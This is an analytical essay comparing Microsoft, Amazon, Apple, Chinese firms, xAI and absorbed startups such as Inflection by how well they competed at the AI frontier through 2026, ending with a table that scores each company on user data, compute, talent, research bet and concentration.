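Microsoft started late because its contract with OpenAI kept it from pursuing human-level AI independently until October 2025. In March 2026 it moved Mustafa Suleyman from running its consumer AI products to a unit focused on building models. In October it announced MAI-Base-2, a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion process each token. Suleyman told employees that it beat the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol after training with a quarter of the compute, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's report.

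The claim may well be true, but it is hard to check because Microsoft made the comparison privately, using confidential information about OpenAI's models. It is also easy to overrate. A base model has been through pretraining only, and most of what separates the leading models in 2026 comes from later stages. GPT-5.6 had come out in July, and OpenAI had already replaced it with GPT-6 Astra. Developers keep finding ways to get the same quality from less compute, so a newer model should need less. Microsoft's released models compete mainly on price. Microsoft AI reports that MAI Code 2 Flash matches GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheap model, at 65 percent of its price. Microsoft also has less to gain than most companies from beating OpenAI, because its stake in OpenAI may be worth more than $100 billion.

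Amazon tried to catch up by concentrating its AI work. It set up a division for general-purpose AI in 2023 under the head of Alexa, and later added the AGI Lab, built around David Luan's team from Adept. Both leaders had left by mid-2026. In July Amazon closed the AGI Lab, which was less than two years old, according to 李, in *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Amazon also stopped developing its two largest Nova models and its video and picture generators, and moved the people and chips to one team under Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who had joined in 2024, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*.

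The team's model, Ergo, came out four months later. Herrera reported that Amazon said Ergo ranked first or second on several internal and public benchmarks, but it trailed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in Amazon's tests on tasks from its own businesses. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, so money wasn't the obstacle. Jason Anderson, an analyst, told Herrera that Amazon had decided to "take a step backwards to take more steps forwards" by competing on cost. Four months is a short trial, since Meta needed about ten months to get from its reorganization to Muse Spark.

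Apple mostly stopped trying to match the frontier itself. In 2024 it planned to use a small model of about 3 billion parameters on its phones and a larger one on servers with its own chips. *Apple’s third-generation Foundation Models explained* (Mendes, 2026) lists five models in its 2026 range, one of which runs on Google's servers. That model powers the new version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. It has 1.2 trillion parameters, and Apple built it on Google's Gemini technology, according to *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026). Siri has an enormous number of users and a very good model, but Apple says that it doesn't store people's requests and that Google can't train on them, so the feedback loop expected in 2016 doesn't operate here. Apple's capital spending was about $13 billion in its 2025 financial year, less than a tenth of what Meta planned for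 2026.

### Chinese companies under the same restrictions

American export rules limit the chips that every Chinese developer can buy, so comparing Chinese companies with each other roughly controls for those limits. The remaining differences favour the large companies. Tencent runs WeChat, which has more than a billion users. Baidu has China's main search logs, and Alibaba has records of the country's purchases. ByteDance, which was too young in 2016 to be expected to lead, has the viewing habits of hundreds of millions of people. All four can afford more chips than Moonshot, DeepSeek or Zhipu.

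These companies' rankings do not follow how much user data they have. On 7 June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max ranked sixth in the world in Meo Advisors' copy of the index, with a score of 56.6, less than five points behind the leader. The startup MiniMax, the phone maker Xiaomi and DeepSeek came next among Chinese developers, followed by Zhipu. Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance had no models in the top fourteen. However, the copy omits at least one high-scoring model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which had scored 54 a week earlier, so a company's absence is only weak evidence that its models scored lower.

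In July, Moonshot overtook Alibaba. Its Kimi K3 scored 57 and came third overall, three points behind Anthropic's best model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Alibaba's answer, Qwen 3.8 27B, was strong for its size. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) marvelled that a model with 27 billion parameters was one point behind a Zhipu model with 753 billion and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion.

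On the harder tests that came out in October, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind the leader, and the best models from Zhipu and DeepSeek were 26 behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 34 percent of the research tasks in these tests, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent. Chinese developers could evidently come close with few chips only on the easier tests.

The large Chinese companies also tried to catch up. Baidu had released a chatbot like ChatGPT before the others, but in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, both Baidu and Tencent began adding R1 to their own search products. This resembled Apple's decision on a smaller scale, since data-rich companies were offering their users a newcomer's model. That June, Baidu also began giving away its Ernie models, which its founder, Robin Li, had long argued for keeping closed. Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI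 researcher, as its chief AI scientist in late 2025, but neither company is near the top yet.

ByteDance's late start set it back. Its chief executive, Liang Rubo, told employees in January 2024 that the company had begun seriously discussing GPT only in 2023. It then built Doubao, which became the most popular chatbot in China, though ByteDance evidently found it easier to attract users than to produce the best model.

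Alibaba differs from Baidu and Tencent in a few ways that could matter. It began training very large models in 2021, earns money renting out computing power, and promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. But Baidu had also built very large models by 2021, so an early start can't be the whole explanation. Alibaba also hedged by paying about $800 million for roughly a third of Moonshot in the startup's early days, much as Amazon and Google bought shares in Anthropic.

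### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. He gave it access to posts on X, the social network he had bought, and a great deal of compute, both of which Anthropic had lacked at the start. In 2024 xAI built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days.

If people write 500 million posts a day on X and each has 30 tokens, a year of posts comes to about 5.5 trillion tokens, more than a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. But posts are short and repetitive, and many are public, so competitors had been able to collect older ones. The posts' main advantage is that they are recent, which helps a chatbot discuss the news.

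xAI did reach the frontier for a while. Grok 4 was first on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in July 2025. In September 2026, Grok 4.6 tied with Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 61, five points behind the leader. By late October Grok 4.7 was outside the top six, and xAI was renting a large part of its computing power to Anthropic. At least half of its 12 founders had left by February 2026.

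A newcomer with chips, money and experienced researchers can evidently get close to the frontier within about two years, faster than most of the presumed leaders did, but staying there is harder. The posts from X don't seem to have made much difference, though xAI has never published a test of their value.

### Three startups that larger companies absorbed

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had excellent researchers and a clear purpose, and all three committed to large language models before ChatGPT was released. Within six months in 2024, each lost its leaders to one of the data-rich companies that had been favored in 2016.

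Inflection is the hardest case for explanations of Anthropic's success. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with another DeepMind researcher and the investor Reid Hoffman. It raised about $1.5 billion. In November 2023 it announced that it had trained its second model with about 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Anthropic's Claude 2. In March 2024 it reported that its next model came close to GPT-4 with 40 percent of the training compute. Suleyman made a similar claim at Microsoft two years later.

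Less than two weeks after that announcement, Suleyman and most of the staff left for Microsoft, which paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. In 2023, Inflection and Anthropic had looked very similar in their researchers, compute and focus, and differed mostly in revenue. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users but earned almost nothing. Anthropic sold its models to businesses, and that revenue helped persuade investors to fund the next, larger model.

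Adept faced the same cost. When Luan and part of his team left for Amazon, Adept said that training its own general-purpose models as well as building agents would have meant devoting much of its attention to fundraising, so it chose to focus on agents. Luan's team had Amazon's resources for about two years, but Amazon then closed their laboratory.

Character.AI is the best test of the feedback loop among the startups. People used it to talk with invented characters, and in June 2024 the company reported handling more than 20,000 requests a second, or about 1.7 billion a day. That is more than the number of daily queries ChatGPT was receiving nine months later, although the two companies may count differently. Character.AI had Shazeer and many conversations to learn from, but it had raised less than $200 million, and most of its users paid nothing. After Google licensed its technology and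 rehired Shazeer in August 2024, Character.AI stopped training large models from scratch and turned to open models from other developers.

These absorptions helped the buyers unevenly. Shazeer became a leader of Gemini, and Google recovered. Microsoft and Amazon gained experienced teams and still trail.

Some startups with similar teams have stayed independent without reaching the frontier. Lambert reports that Mistral announced a model with a score of 38 in October 2026, and that Meta released a stronger open model before Mistral's was available.

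### Scoring the companies

The table scores each company on the five explanations, with 2 for strong, 1 for partial and 0 for weak. User data means what the company could use when it began building large language models, so OpenAI's later conversations with users don't count. Research bet means how committed the company was to such models before ChatGPT. Compute means how much computing power its own researchers could use compared with the leaders at the time. Talent means people who had already trained leading models. Concentration means whether one general-purpose model had priority for those people and chips. The compute, talent and concentration scores describe late 2026 unless the table gives a date.

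| Company | User data | Compute | Talent | Research bet | Concentration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, late 2022 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Behind OpenAI |
| Google, late 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Frontier |
| Meta, April 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Far behind |
| Meta, late 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Close, then behind |
| Microsoft | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Behind |
| Amazon | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Behind |
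| Apple | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Relies on Google |
| IBM | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Far behind |
| Baidu | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Behind |
| Alibaba | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Close in May, now uncertain |
| Tencent | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Behind |
| ByteDance | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Popular chatbot, model not near the top |
| OpenAI | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Frontier |
| Anthropic | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Frontier |
| xAI | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Close, then behind |
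| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Close in early 2025, then behind |
| Moonshot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Close in July, then behind |
| Zhipu | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Behind |
| Inflection, early 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Absorbed by Microsoft |
| Adept, early 2024 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Absorbed by Amazon |
| Character.AI, mid-2024 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Absorbed by Google |

All three frontier developers score 2 for compute, talent and concentration, so these factors look necessary for leading in late 2026. They look less necessary for coming close, because Moonshot was within three points of the top in July with few chips, though on tests that understated the differences between models. User data is not necessary, since OpenAI and Anthropic started with none. An early research bet looks helpful but not essential, since Google's was half-hearted and xAI came close without one.

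No single factor looks sufficient. Tencent and Apple had user data, Meta had compute in 2025, and Character.AI had talent and an early bet. Even a combination isn't enough, because Inflection has the same five scores as Anthropic. Google's two rows come closest to a controlled experiment because only concentration changes between them, but the table leaves out Google's new willingness to release chatbots and what it could learn from watching OpenAI.

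The scores also depend on judgement, and hindsight affects some columns more than others. Anyone could have looked up user data and the date of a research bet in advance, but talent and concentration are much harder to score without knowing who won. Amazon gets a 2 for closing projects in July, and if Ergo had been very successful, the Ergo team would probably have a 2 for talent as well.

Three leaders is also a very small sample. If the scores had nothing to do with success and every company had an even chance of scoring a 2 on each factor, all three leaders would share a 2 on at least one of the five factors 49 percent of the time, and on three or more only 1.6 percent of the time. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and took its methods with them. Counting the two companies as one case raises these chances to 76 percent and 10 percent.
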